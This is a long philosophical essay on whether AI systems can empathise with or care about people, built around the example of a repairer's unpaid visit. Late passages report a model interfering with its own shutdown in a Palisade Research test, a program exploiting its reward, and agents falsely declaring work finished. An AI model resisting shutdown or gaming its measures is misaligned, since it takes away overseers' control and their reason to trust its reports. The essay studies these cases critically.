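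Montemayor and colleagues argue that AI can't empathise. They start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that a man doesn't find out he is sad by noticing that his head is hanging. So when he empathises with a sad woman, her feelings affect him, and this resonance guides what he imagines. He doesn't match her drooping head to his own and infer that she must feel what he felt. They think AI can only do this matching and inferring.

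Wittgenstein may be right about people, but language models don't work by matching themselves to others either. A model learned from text how people tend to feel in various situations, and it can apply this to a new person without consulting any feelings of its own. This may be a poor substitute for resonance when a doctor has to follow small shifts in a patient's mood. But Montemayor and colleagues accept that AI "may be quite good at cognitive empathy", and a model needs little else to explain the repairer's visit.

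They also argue that because AI has no intention to help, any help it gives is right only by accident. This is an unusual use of "accident". If a model's explanation changed correctly whenever someone changed the facts, we would not normally call its success luck, even if it had no intention to help.

Montemayor and colleagues say that the patient needs to feel something, but the doctor needs no special inner sensation as long as she attentively follows the patient's emotions. Because their argument doesn't depend on conscious experience, they avoid a long dispute about machine consciousness. But this also makes the argument less helpful to Smith, who says that a being without emotions can't understand one that has them. Montemayor and colleagues do require both parties to be emotional beings, but on their account the machine's main defect is a lack of caring more than a lack of feeling,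 since nothing motivates it to attend to the patient.

Much of their evidence also concerns what patients perceive. A patient who senses that her doctor is worried may trust him more, but this doesn't show that his worry helped him understand her. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) usefully distinguishes care in which patients only need assistance from care in which they must also feel that someone values them, such as long-term therapy. Someone who asks a chatbot why the repairer came back usually wants neither kind of care.

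### Empathy that costs nothing

The psychologist Anat Perry offers a different reason to distrust artificial empathy. In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), she argues that an AI gives up nothing by responding, so its response can't show recipients that they are important to it. A friend who listens for an hour gives up time they could have spent on something else.

In the same way, the repairer's long trip showed more about how much he cared than a quick favour would have, and a favour that took no effort would have shown almost nothing. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) extends the idea to the future, arguing that genuine empathy leads people to expect closeness and commitment later, but stops doing so when it becomes effortless or automated.

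*The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) offers some experimental support. It describes experiments that varied how much effort went into telling a personal story and into responding to it. People reported more empathy, trust and support when they perceived more human effort.

But effort shows commitment, not accuracy. One friend may see at once why the repairer went back, while another needs an hour of questions and understands it no better. A friend can also listen attentively for an hour and still get it wrong. Perry gives a good reason why the customer might value the repairer's visit more than a kind message from a chatbot, but her argument doesn't show that the chatbot would be wrong about why he came. A chatbot could even explain her point about effort correctly.

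### Crockett on compassion and know-how

In *What AI Can't Know*, a December 2026 essay in the Buddhist magazine *Lion's Roar*, the Princeton psychologist M. J. Crockett argues that compassion cannot be programmed. Crockett is responding to the idea that Buddhist ethics could make AI good, and holds that ethical wisdom is embodied, depends on relationships, and passes from one person to another through living contact. Crockett describes lying in the grass under aspens with their teacher, Roshi Joan Halifax, a few days before Halifax had heart surgery, and writes that "you can't lie in the grass with a chatbot", even if someone builds a virtual Halifax one day.

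Crockett was distracted that afternoon and worried for weeks that they had wasted what might have been their last moments with Halifax. They had failed to practise the lesson of attention, and reading about attention would not have taught it to them. They also say the Buddhist teaching that life is suffering and nothing lasts freed them from hoping to find perfect right answers. If goodness is learned through practice rather than by finding such answers, a system that can quote any sutra may still lack what the sutras are meant to cultivate.

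Francisco Varela's book *Ethical Know-How* (1999) gives a fuller argument for a similar view. Varela thought that good people mostly respond to situations directly, the way a skilled driver responds to the road, and deliberate only when that fails. The Carnegie medallists who acted before thinking seem to fit his description. If Varela is right, looking for the reasoning behind the repairer's visit may misrepresent it, because he might simply have seen the rail and known what to do.

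The best reply to Crockett is that having a skill is different from understanding someone else who has it. A sports commentator can explain a pass she could never have made, and the player who made it may explain it badly. Someone who has been cared for, or has helped a frightened person down a staircase, may notice things that a reader of novels would miss, so Crockett's view supports the worry about noticing. But people who have never met the repairer can understand a written account of his visit, although nobody passed it to them hand to hand. If text is enough for them, Crockett needs to show that they are relying on something bodily that a model can't get any other way.

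Crockett has a stronger objection to the evidence. In *How did we come to expect so much from AI machines*, Ross (2026) reports a talk in which Crockett said that computer tasks tend to be decontextualized, engineered, anonymized and disembodied, or "DEAD". One example was a game in which people receive $10 and may share it with a stranger, which Crockett called a "narrow sliver" of human generosity. The same objection applies to any short story about a stair rail. Good scores on such stories would not show that a model could understand the many small favours neighbours do each other over twenty years, most of which nobody writes down.

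### What psychopathy can show

Some people recognise others' emotions well but share little of their distress. Montemayor and colleagues warn that AI with only cognitive empathy might be "psychopathic" in this sense, and *Care Norms and Carebots* (Respess, 2026) raises a similar worry about "sociopathic caregiving". People with psychopathy therefore offer a partial test of whether understanding care requires affective empathy.

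In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), R. J. R. Blair compared the moral understanding of ten psychopathic patients in British secure hospitals with that of ten other patients there. Each heard stories about children who broke moral rules, for example by hitting another child, or conventions, for example by talking in class. Blair asked whether each act was wrong, how serious it was, why it was wrong, and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Even young children usually answer that a teacher can permit talking but not hitting.

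The patients without psychopathy distinguished talking in class, which a teacher could permit, from hitting, which would be wrong whatever the teacher said. Those with psychopathy mostly did not. They said both would be wrong whatever the teacher said, although Blair had expected them to treat both as things a teacher could permit. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong. Blair concluded that people normally learn what is special about moral rules partly because a victim's distress disturbs them.

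His participants were locked up and may instead have called everything wrong to look reformed. In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl redesigned the task to deal with this. They gave 109 prisoners a mixed list of acts and told them how many would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. Calling every act a moral wrong would no longer make a prisoner look good, because half of the answers would be mistakes.

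The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts. Some components of the score did, as did IQ, so the study doesn't rule out every effect of reduced feeling. But it was much larger than Blair's, and it removed the most likely cause of his strange result. A later meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld (2018) found only small links between psychopathy and moral judgement across many studies. The evidence no longer supports the claim that people who share little of others' distress can't tell what is morally wrong.

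Sorting acts correctly does not require understanding them. A prisoner could do it just by knowing how most people regard hitting, like the child who takes her mother's word that the repairer's visit was good. Blair's finding about explanations is more relevant, because it concerns whether people see that harm to a victim is what makes an act wrong. The language models in the studies of Dr Bauer and Stephan had almost the opposite problem. They mentioned concern for others too readily, which we would not expect if a lack of affective empathy always kept one from noticing other people's welfare. The models might have learned this habit from their training text, but people may also learn much of what they know about kindness from what others say and write.

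Other experiments suggest that shared feeling affects what people notice without being asked. Lindsay Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers (2018) showed 106 male prisoners a figure in a room with dots on the walls and asked how many dots the prisoners could see. Most people answer more slowly when the figure can see a different number, because they can't help taking its viewpoint into account. Prisoners with higher psychopathy scores showed less of this effect, although they could report the figure's viewpoint when asked. This resembles the gap in language models between stating what a person knows and using that information. In people, a spontaneous response to others might help close such a gap, but a reminder was mostly enough for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that things other than feeling can close it too.

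Even so, people with psychopathy are an imperfect comparison for machines. They get angry, want things and fear some outcomes, and they grew up among other people. They may also be able to share feelings when they try. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people as they watched videos of one hand stroking, hitting or rejecting another. Brain regions involved in feeling such touches responded less in the offenders, but the difference shrank a lot when the researchers asked everyone to try to feel with the people in the videos. The psychopathy evidence therefore suggests that understanding is possible with much less shared distress than usual, but it doesn't show whether understanding is possible for a being that has never felt anything.

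### Replies that make people feel understood

In other studies, people rate how empathic a reply seems. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review by Desmond Ong and colleagues, reports that people rate AI-written text as more empathic than human writing, but rate a text as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it.

In *The AI empathy paradox*, published in January 2026, a team led by Joshua Wenger reports four studies in which participants could choose whether to receive an empathic response from a person or from ChatGPT. They chose the person 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI's responses as more empathic and said these made them feel more heard.

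In nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, Matan Rubin, Perry and colleagues showed people AI-written replies and varied only who was said to have written them. Participants found the replies more supportive and caring when they believed a human had written them, according to Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*. British Friends of the Hebrew University, in an article of the same title, adds that the effect was strongest for replies that emphasised shared emotion or genuine care, and that some participants would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get one from an AI immediately.

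*AI is beating doctors at empathy* (Howick, 2025) describes a review of 15 studies in which raters compared written replies from AI and from health professionals without knowing which was which. In one of the best-known studies of this kind, John Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 medical questions from an online forum. Health professionals judged 45% of the chatbot's replies to be empathic or very empathic, compared with about 5% of the doctors' replies. The doctors' replies were about a quarter as long on average.

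The raters in that study were not the people who asked the questions, so their scores don't show whether any patient felt understood, let alone whether the chatbot understood one. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz objects that someone who writes an empathic reply on request is giving a performance, and that raters judge its quality. The paediatrician and bioethicist John Lantos, in *Empathy in the Age of AI*, similarly thinks that standard assessments mostly capture a warm tone and expressions of sympathy. A doctor who understands a patient perfectly but writes two curt sentences will score badly.

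Feeling understood is a poor guide to being understood, even when the person with the problem does the rating. In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students what they thought were individual personality sketches. The sketches were all identical, but the students rated their accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average. The psychologist Mark Thornton suggested to the Association for Psychological Science that AI gets high ratings because a model blends how countless people have comforted each other, which smooths away the mistakes an individual might make. Such a reply could suit almost anyone who is grieving without showing much grasp of this particular person's grief.

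Researchers could check this by sometimes giving people a reply that the model wrote for someone else with a similar problem. If those people felt just as understood, that feeling would come mostly from the reply's warmth.

The studies of labels make the separation even clearer, because changing the name above a sentence doesn't change how well it describes someone's feelings. The lower ratings for AI need not reflect prejudice. People who want someone to feel with them, or to care what happens next, have good reason to consider who wrote a reply. Their preference is evidence of what they want from a reply, but an explanation of the repairer's motive isn't usually meant to comfort anyone.

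Researchers can measure understanding directly by comparing an observer's guess with what the other person had in mind. The psychologist William Ickes and colleagues developed a method in which people watch a recording of their own conversation and write down what they were thinking or feeling at particular moments. Observers watch the same recording and guess, and judges score how closely the guesses match. For a favour, the repairer could write down what was on his mind before he set out on Saturday, and researchers could give a model and some people the same account of his week and ask them to guess what he wrote. Scores would not depend on how sympathetic anyone sounded, but the test would favour thoughts he could put into words, and he could still be wrong about what moved him.

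## Whether understanding care requires caring about something

The prisoners in the studies of psychopathy shared little of other people's distress, but they still had plenty to gain and lose, whereas a language model may have nothing to gain or lose. Some philosophers think this matters more than a lack of feeling. In their view, a machine has no stake in anything, so it can't understand why the repairer went back.

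### Why Haugeland thought computers cannot read

The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". He was writing about programs meant to understand ordinary language. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University lecture notes on his essay, retells his example of a friend whose pet rat followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She "very sheepishly" let down her jeans and pulled it out, to applause from passers-by. German has different words for "sheepish", depending on whether it means simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought that a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating how embarrassing the moment was, and that only a being with a sense of itself to protect could do so.

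This no longer works well as a test for machines. A person who does something sheepishly in front of a crowd with her jeans down is almost certainly bashful, and a model can learn that from text. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, accepts that language models now seem to meet the other conditions Haugeland set for making sense of a text. For example, ChatGPT can tell that "it" refers to the raincoat in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." But Lemelin defends Haugeland's conclusion that only a being that cares can read. He thinks caring changes what a reader's abilities are, rather than being added to abilities that people and models share. On Lemelin's view, if a model and a neighbour explained the repairer's visit in identical words, only the neighbour would have understood it.

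No test of a model's answers could count against this view, so it needs a separate argument. Haugeland gave one in a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. He held that a thought can be about something only if it can be wrong about that thing. Scientists risk being wrong when they test a theory, and someone who didn't care whether the theory conflicted with the observations couldn't be a scientist. Similarly, if a neighbour thinks that the repairer came back for the customer's safety, then hears that he only wanted his drill, her mistake should bother her. A model told about the drill will produce a new explanation, but on Haugeland's view it was never committed to the old one.

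This account explains well why people correct their mistakes, but it is less convincing about what understanding is. A chess player whose interest in the game helped her learn it can still see why a move is good after she loses that interest, though she may get rusty. Similarly, a model's explanations might depend on the care of the people who wrote its training text and corrected its answers, even if the model itself doesn't care about anything.

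### What a stake adds to a preference

Frankfurt (1982), in *The importance of what we care about*, gives a more precise account of caring. Someone who cares about a thing identifies with it, so that he loses when it does badly and gains when it does well. The repairer cares about the customer in this sense if her fall would be a loss to him, too. Frankfurt also thinks that caring has to last. A desire may be momentary, but a person who cares about something keeps guiding what he does by it. The weight λ in the earlier formula measures only how much the customer's benefit counted when the repairer decided to go back, not whether he worried about her on the Wednesday before or how he would feel if she fell.

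People can't usually choose what to care about. Frankfurt describes a mother who is tempted to abandon her child and finds that she can't. He thinks how she cares about the child is more likely to explain this than any thought of duty. Archer reads heroes who say "I had to" in a similar way.

A chess program has a goal in the sense that it picks moves that tend to win, but it loses nothing when it is checkmated. Brian Cantwell Smith, in *Reckoning and Judgment*, would call what it does reckoning, the kind of calculation computers are very good at. He contrasts reckoning with judgment, deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* explains that he follows Haugeland in thinking that machine-learning systems have no "skin in the game". His complaint isn't that machines lack emotion, since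 he describes judgment as dispassionate.

Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that this idea of judgment is "highly idealized", though she thinks it may still be an appropriate standard for intelligence. Her objection is stronger when the question is about understanding a favour. A neighbour who has never met the customer can explain why the repairer's van is back and then forget about it. Most people would still say that the neighbour understood, even though she committed herself to very little.

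### Spivak's heartbeat

Mathematician David Spivak's *Who cares about a computation?* (2026) starts with the people who did calculations for a living before machines took over. Alan Turing modeled how they worked. They read, erased and wrote symbols on a page, turned the page and kept track of where they were. His model left out why they did it. Some cared about the mission, some about their families, and some about doing mathematics well. Spivak compares today's computers to a wire that conducts current but supplies no voltage of its own.

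He admits he has no theory of care but offers a provisional definition. To care about something is to see a possibility for it, such as a happy life for a child, and to stay faithful to that possibility "beyond any particular model, measurement, or goal". If a measurement stops tracking how the child is doing, someone who cares will want to find out what went wrong.

Suppose a hospital puts a computer in charge of a patient and defines success as detecting a heartbeat. Unless another rule prevented it, the computer might install a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat while the patient dies. A person who cared about the patient would see that the measure had failed and go to help. She doesn't have a perfect definition either, but she responds to the patient's actual condition, which no definition fully captures.

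Real programs have exploited their goals in a similar way. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes a soccer program from the 1990s whose designers rewarded it with a fraction of a goal whenever it took possession of the ball. It learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate its paddle, taking possession many times a second. Christian also describes how the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths praised his daughter for sweeping up some crumbs, and she tipped them back onto the floor and swept them up again for more praise. She perhaps didn't care about a clean floor, but she cared about many other things. Exploiting a measure may therefore show that someone doesn't care about what it was meant to measure, but it doesn't show that they care about nothing.

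The stair rail's inspection could also fail to measure safety. If an inspector only checks whether the rail wobbles, somebody could pass by wedging it with cardboard. A repairer who cared about the customer would not leave it like that. To explain why he wouldn't, an onlooker has to see that the inspection was meant to keep the customer safe and that cardboard won't. The onlooker doesn't have to want to fix the rail. In the same way, a system could recognise that the heartbeat was fake and still do nothing about it. Spivak's example therefore seems to separate caring from understanding. He also writes that we understand people "by understanding what they care about", which doesn't require us to care about the same things.

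Spivak comes closest to the repairer's case when he describes his own work. When a session with a language model goes badly, he gives up on it, but the project stays with him as "unfinished business" and he later returns to it. The computer, he writes, "returns only if I call it back". Spivak attributes his own return to care, though part of it may be the ordinary pull of an interrupted task.

He offers less evidence that the models don't care. It feels obvious to him, and he reports that they do a poor job unless he keeps checking on them. But a helper's reliability doesn't show whether it cares, since a devoted friend can be unreliable and a dishwasher can be very reliable.

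### Machines with something to lose

Spivak thinks machines could care, and he bets that someone will invent what he calls "careputers". He imagines an AI that looks after the servers it runs on. To care about them, it would have to be bothered by their decline as well as track their condition, and fixing them would have to be the easiest way to stop the bother. An AI that could simply switch off the warning would care no more than a machine that plays heartbeat sounds. Spivak says he doesn't know how to specify this part. In animals, evolution solved this problem, because organisms whose signals were wrong or easy to override tended not to survive.

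In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio suggested building machines that have to keep themselves going. Living things keep their temperature, energy and other conditions within the limits they need to survive, a process called homeostasis. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* explains that, on Damasio's theory, feelings register whether an organism's chances of survival are getting better or worse. According to *Artificial consciousness*, Man and Damasio concluded that a machine with homeostatic processes could, under certain conditions, acquire a source of motivation and a way to evaluate its own behaviour, much as feelings provide these for animals. They proposed using soft robotics, which builds robots from flexible materials. A soft skin full of sensors could detect a small tear long before the robot stopped working.

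Simpler robots with needs already exist. *A biologically inspired decision-making system for the autonomous adaptive behavior of social robots* describes several, including a version of Sony's robot dog Aibo that acted to satisfy artificial physiological needs. These needs were quantities in a program, and an engineer could presumably have reset them. A robot whose body could fail would have a more convincing stake, but only in its own survival. That wouldn't be enough for it to understand the repairer, since a cat also has a stake in its own survival and doesn't understand why he came back.

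It is harder to say whether understanding care requires having a stake in something. Rousse (2026), in *AI's Indifferent Intelligence*, asks whether something without a vulnerable and finite body can care, "or really understand beings who care". These two questions could have different answers.

### Explaining a devotion one does not share

People can understand motives they have never had. For example, a historian with no religious beliefs can explain why a medieval woman chose to spend the rest of her life in a sealed cell beside a church.

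Haugeland thought that a system would need "ego involvement", his term for a person's stake in how things go for her, to understand talk about people. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990), a reply to Haugeland, argues that he never showed that understanding ego involvement requires simulating the processes behind it. It adds that even if understanding did require this, a system could simulate ego involvement without having any. A historian does something like this when she supposes that salvation matters more than freedom and reasons from there.

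A defender of Haugeland can answer that she manages this only because she cares about something else, such as her children or her reputation. She knows what it is for something to matter, so she only has to imagine caring about something different. A machine that cared about nothing would have no such experience to draw on.

The reply is good, but it is hard to test on people because everyone who understands anything also cares about something. This overlap doesn't show that understanding requires caring. To find out whether it does, researchers need to find cases in which caring falls sharply and check whether understanding falls with it.

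Some brain injuries take away most of a person's drive but leave their intellect largely intact. In 1989 the neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described eight such patients, who had damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to start actions. People with this condition may sit for hours doing nothing, yet respond quite normally when prompted, rather like Spivak's computer. If they could still explain why the repairer went back, that would be evidence that understanding doesn't need much current motivation. Researchers don't seem to have asked them about favours. Even if they could explain it, the defender could say that they were drawing on what they had cared about before the injury. No human case could rule this out, because everyone grows up caring about something.

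Researchers could run a different test on AI models. A model has no free time to lose and doesn't get tired, so if it had to judge other people's burdens by its own, it should underestimate how much they mind giving up time or doing tiring work. Researchers could ask people how much they would mind driving for two hours, lending $50 or admitting a mistake to a friend, and ask a model to predict the answers. If it consistently underestimated how much people mind the tiring favours, that would support the view that it needs something of its own to lose. Accurate predictions would suggest that it had learned from text how much people mind these things. Lemelin thinks that matching answers may come from different abilities, so he could dismiss accurate predictions. But then he couldn't consistently treat mistakes as evidence for his view.

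### When an agent goes back to unfinished work

Developers also run language models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, such as editing files or sending messages. Some of these agents now go back to unfinished work without a person telling them to, which seems to be what Spivak said computers don't do.

In the clearest documented cases, other software prompts AI systems to return to their work. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an agent whose programming project was too long for a single session. Each new session began with no memory of the last, and sometimes a later session would see that a lot of work had been done and declare the whole project finished. Anthropic's engineers therefore had the first session write a long list of features, all marked as failing, and had each later session read the list and the previous session's notes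 before choosing what to do next. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that became popular in early 2026, uses a timer that its developers call a heartbeat. The timer starts the assistant at regular intervals, such as every half hour, to check whether anything needs attention.

The timer doesn't show that the agent doesn't care. The repairer might have written "stair rail" on his calendar, and we wouldn't think less of him for needing the reminder, because he wrote it out of concern for the customer. But a developer or user usually sets an agent's timer. An agent that set its own reminder without being asked would be a closer parallel, though we would still have to find out what the reminder was for.

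Some AI agents have tried to keep working when they were supposed to stop. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave several models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down if they asked for another one. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. The researchers suggested that training might have rewarded models for getting around obstacles to finishing a task. Nobody needed the answers to those problems, so o3's behaviour looks more like that of the repairer who has to finish the shelf than that of the one who cares about the customer.

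The shelf example suggests a way to tell the difference. Researchers could give an agent a useful job, then interrupt it and let it learn that the person no longer needs the result. An agent that responded to the person's needs should stop. Researchers could also use Spivak's test by making it easy for the agent to delete the reminder without doing the work. If the agent kept the reminder until the job was done, and later checked that the result still helped the person, its behaviour would be much closer to what he means by care. But developers could train an agent to do all of this, so it would remain unclear whether the agent lost anything when the person did.

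The evidence would be even less relevant to understanding. OpenClaw's timer sits outside the language model, so adding it doesn't change what the model can work out about other people. The model should explain why the repairer went back equally well with or without the timer. If a timer isn't care, as seems right, then the ability to resume work unprompted isn't good evidence of care.

Developers have been cautious about saying that their models care. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants its models to have, says that Anthropic wants Claude to care about the people it deals with and hopes its helpfulness will come from "self-assured generosity" and not from servility. The constitution presents this as an aim, without claiming that Claude does care, and says that Anthropic is very uncertain about Claude's nature. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's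 work on model behaviour, wrote in 2025 that the company wanted ChatGPT to be warm without seeking emotional bonds or pursuing its own agenda. Anyone who cares about something in Frankfurt's sense does have an agenda of their own, so OpenAI seems to have wanted ChatGPT to have a caring manner more than it wanted ChatGPT to care.

### Whether a machine can do more than its duty

If Anthropic wants Claude to be generous, it must be possible for a machine to give more than it owes. In *The possibilities of machine morality*, the philosopher Jonathan Pengelly (2023) doubts that this idea makes sense without substantial revision. He also criticises machine ethics, the study of how machines could act morally, for concentrating on duties and neglecting the rest of morality.

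Pengelly argues that human limits help determine what we can reasonably expect of each other. People get tired and have their own lives to lead. It would be too much to demand that the repairer spend every free day on other people's houses, which is part of why a visit on one of those days can be a gift. Machines don't share these limits, so the usual reasons for not requiring the best act may not apply to them. Pengelly concludes that machine supererogation, if it is possible at all, "would require a very different justificatory basis to be coherent".

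On Raz's account of acts beyond duty, the repairer may stay at home because he is free to pursue his own goals. A repair robot with no goals of its own would have nothing for that permission to protect. If mending the rail were the best thing the robot could do, and nobody else needed the robot that day, it is hard to see why the job would be optional.

The visit would still use electricity and wear out parts, but the robot's owner would normally pay for those. If the robot went without permission, it would be giving away something that belonged to the owner. If the owner sent it, we would probably thank the owner.

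Haugeland's own account of what machines lack also leaves little room for favours. In the interview, he says that the deepest essence of humanity includes the ability to tell what one is told to do from what one ought to do, which he is confident computational machines lack. But nobody told the repairer to go back, and if "ought" is taken to imply a duty, it isn't true that he ought to have gone. A machine could refuse every bad order, do its duty perfectly and never do anyone a favour. Haugeland does add that taking responsibility means deciding who one is, and doing a favour can be part of deciding that.

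A machine that serves thousands of people can't do its best for all of them at once. But this is a problem of sharing its time fairly, and it doesn't give the machine anything of its own to sacrifice. A robot of the kind that Man and Damasio propose might be different. If it reached the customer by using up power it needed to keep running, it would be risking its own survival. We could then ask whether anyone had the right to demand this of it, much as Urmson asked about the soldier and the grenade. Pengelly leaves open whether moral machines exist, because his argument is about which moral concepts would fit them.

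### Understanding a sacrifice one could not make

Even if machines can't do more than their duty, they might still understand people who do. Perfectionists think nobody can do more than duty requires, yet they understand the idea well enough to argue against it. A billionaire can't make a sacrifice by giving $30 to a shelter, but she can see why the same gift from a pensioner is generous. A man who can no longer leave his bed can't mend anyone's stairs, but he may understand perfectly well why someone else would.

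All of these people know what it is to give something up, so Haugeland's defender can repeat the reply about the historian. But the examples help identify what an observer needs to know. She has to see that the repairer was free to stay at home. We could test whether a model recognizes this by checking whether its verdict changes when he has made a promise. She also has to know roughly how much he gave up by visiting. He gives up more if his daughter is home for the weekend than if he would have spent Saturday with a newspaper, and he may give up very little if he wanted an excuse to leave the house. A being with nothing to lose seems most likely to go wrong in judging this, and the comparison of time and money above would be one way to find out.

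A male obstetrician will never give birth, and many mothers would say there is something about labour he doesn't understand. They may be right, but he can still know better than most of them why a particular labour has stalled. Someone who asks why the repairer came back on Saturday is usually asking for an explanation like the obstetrician's.
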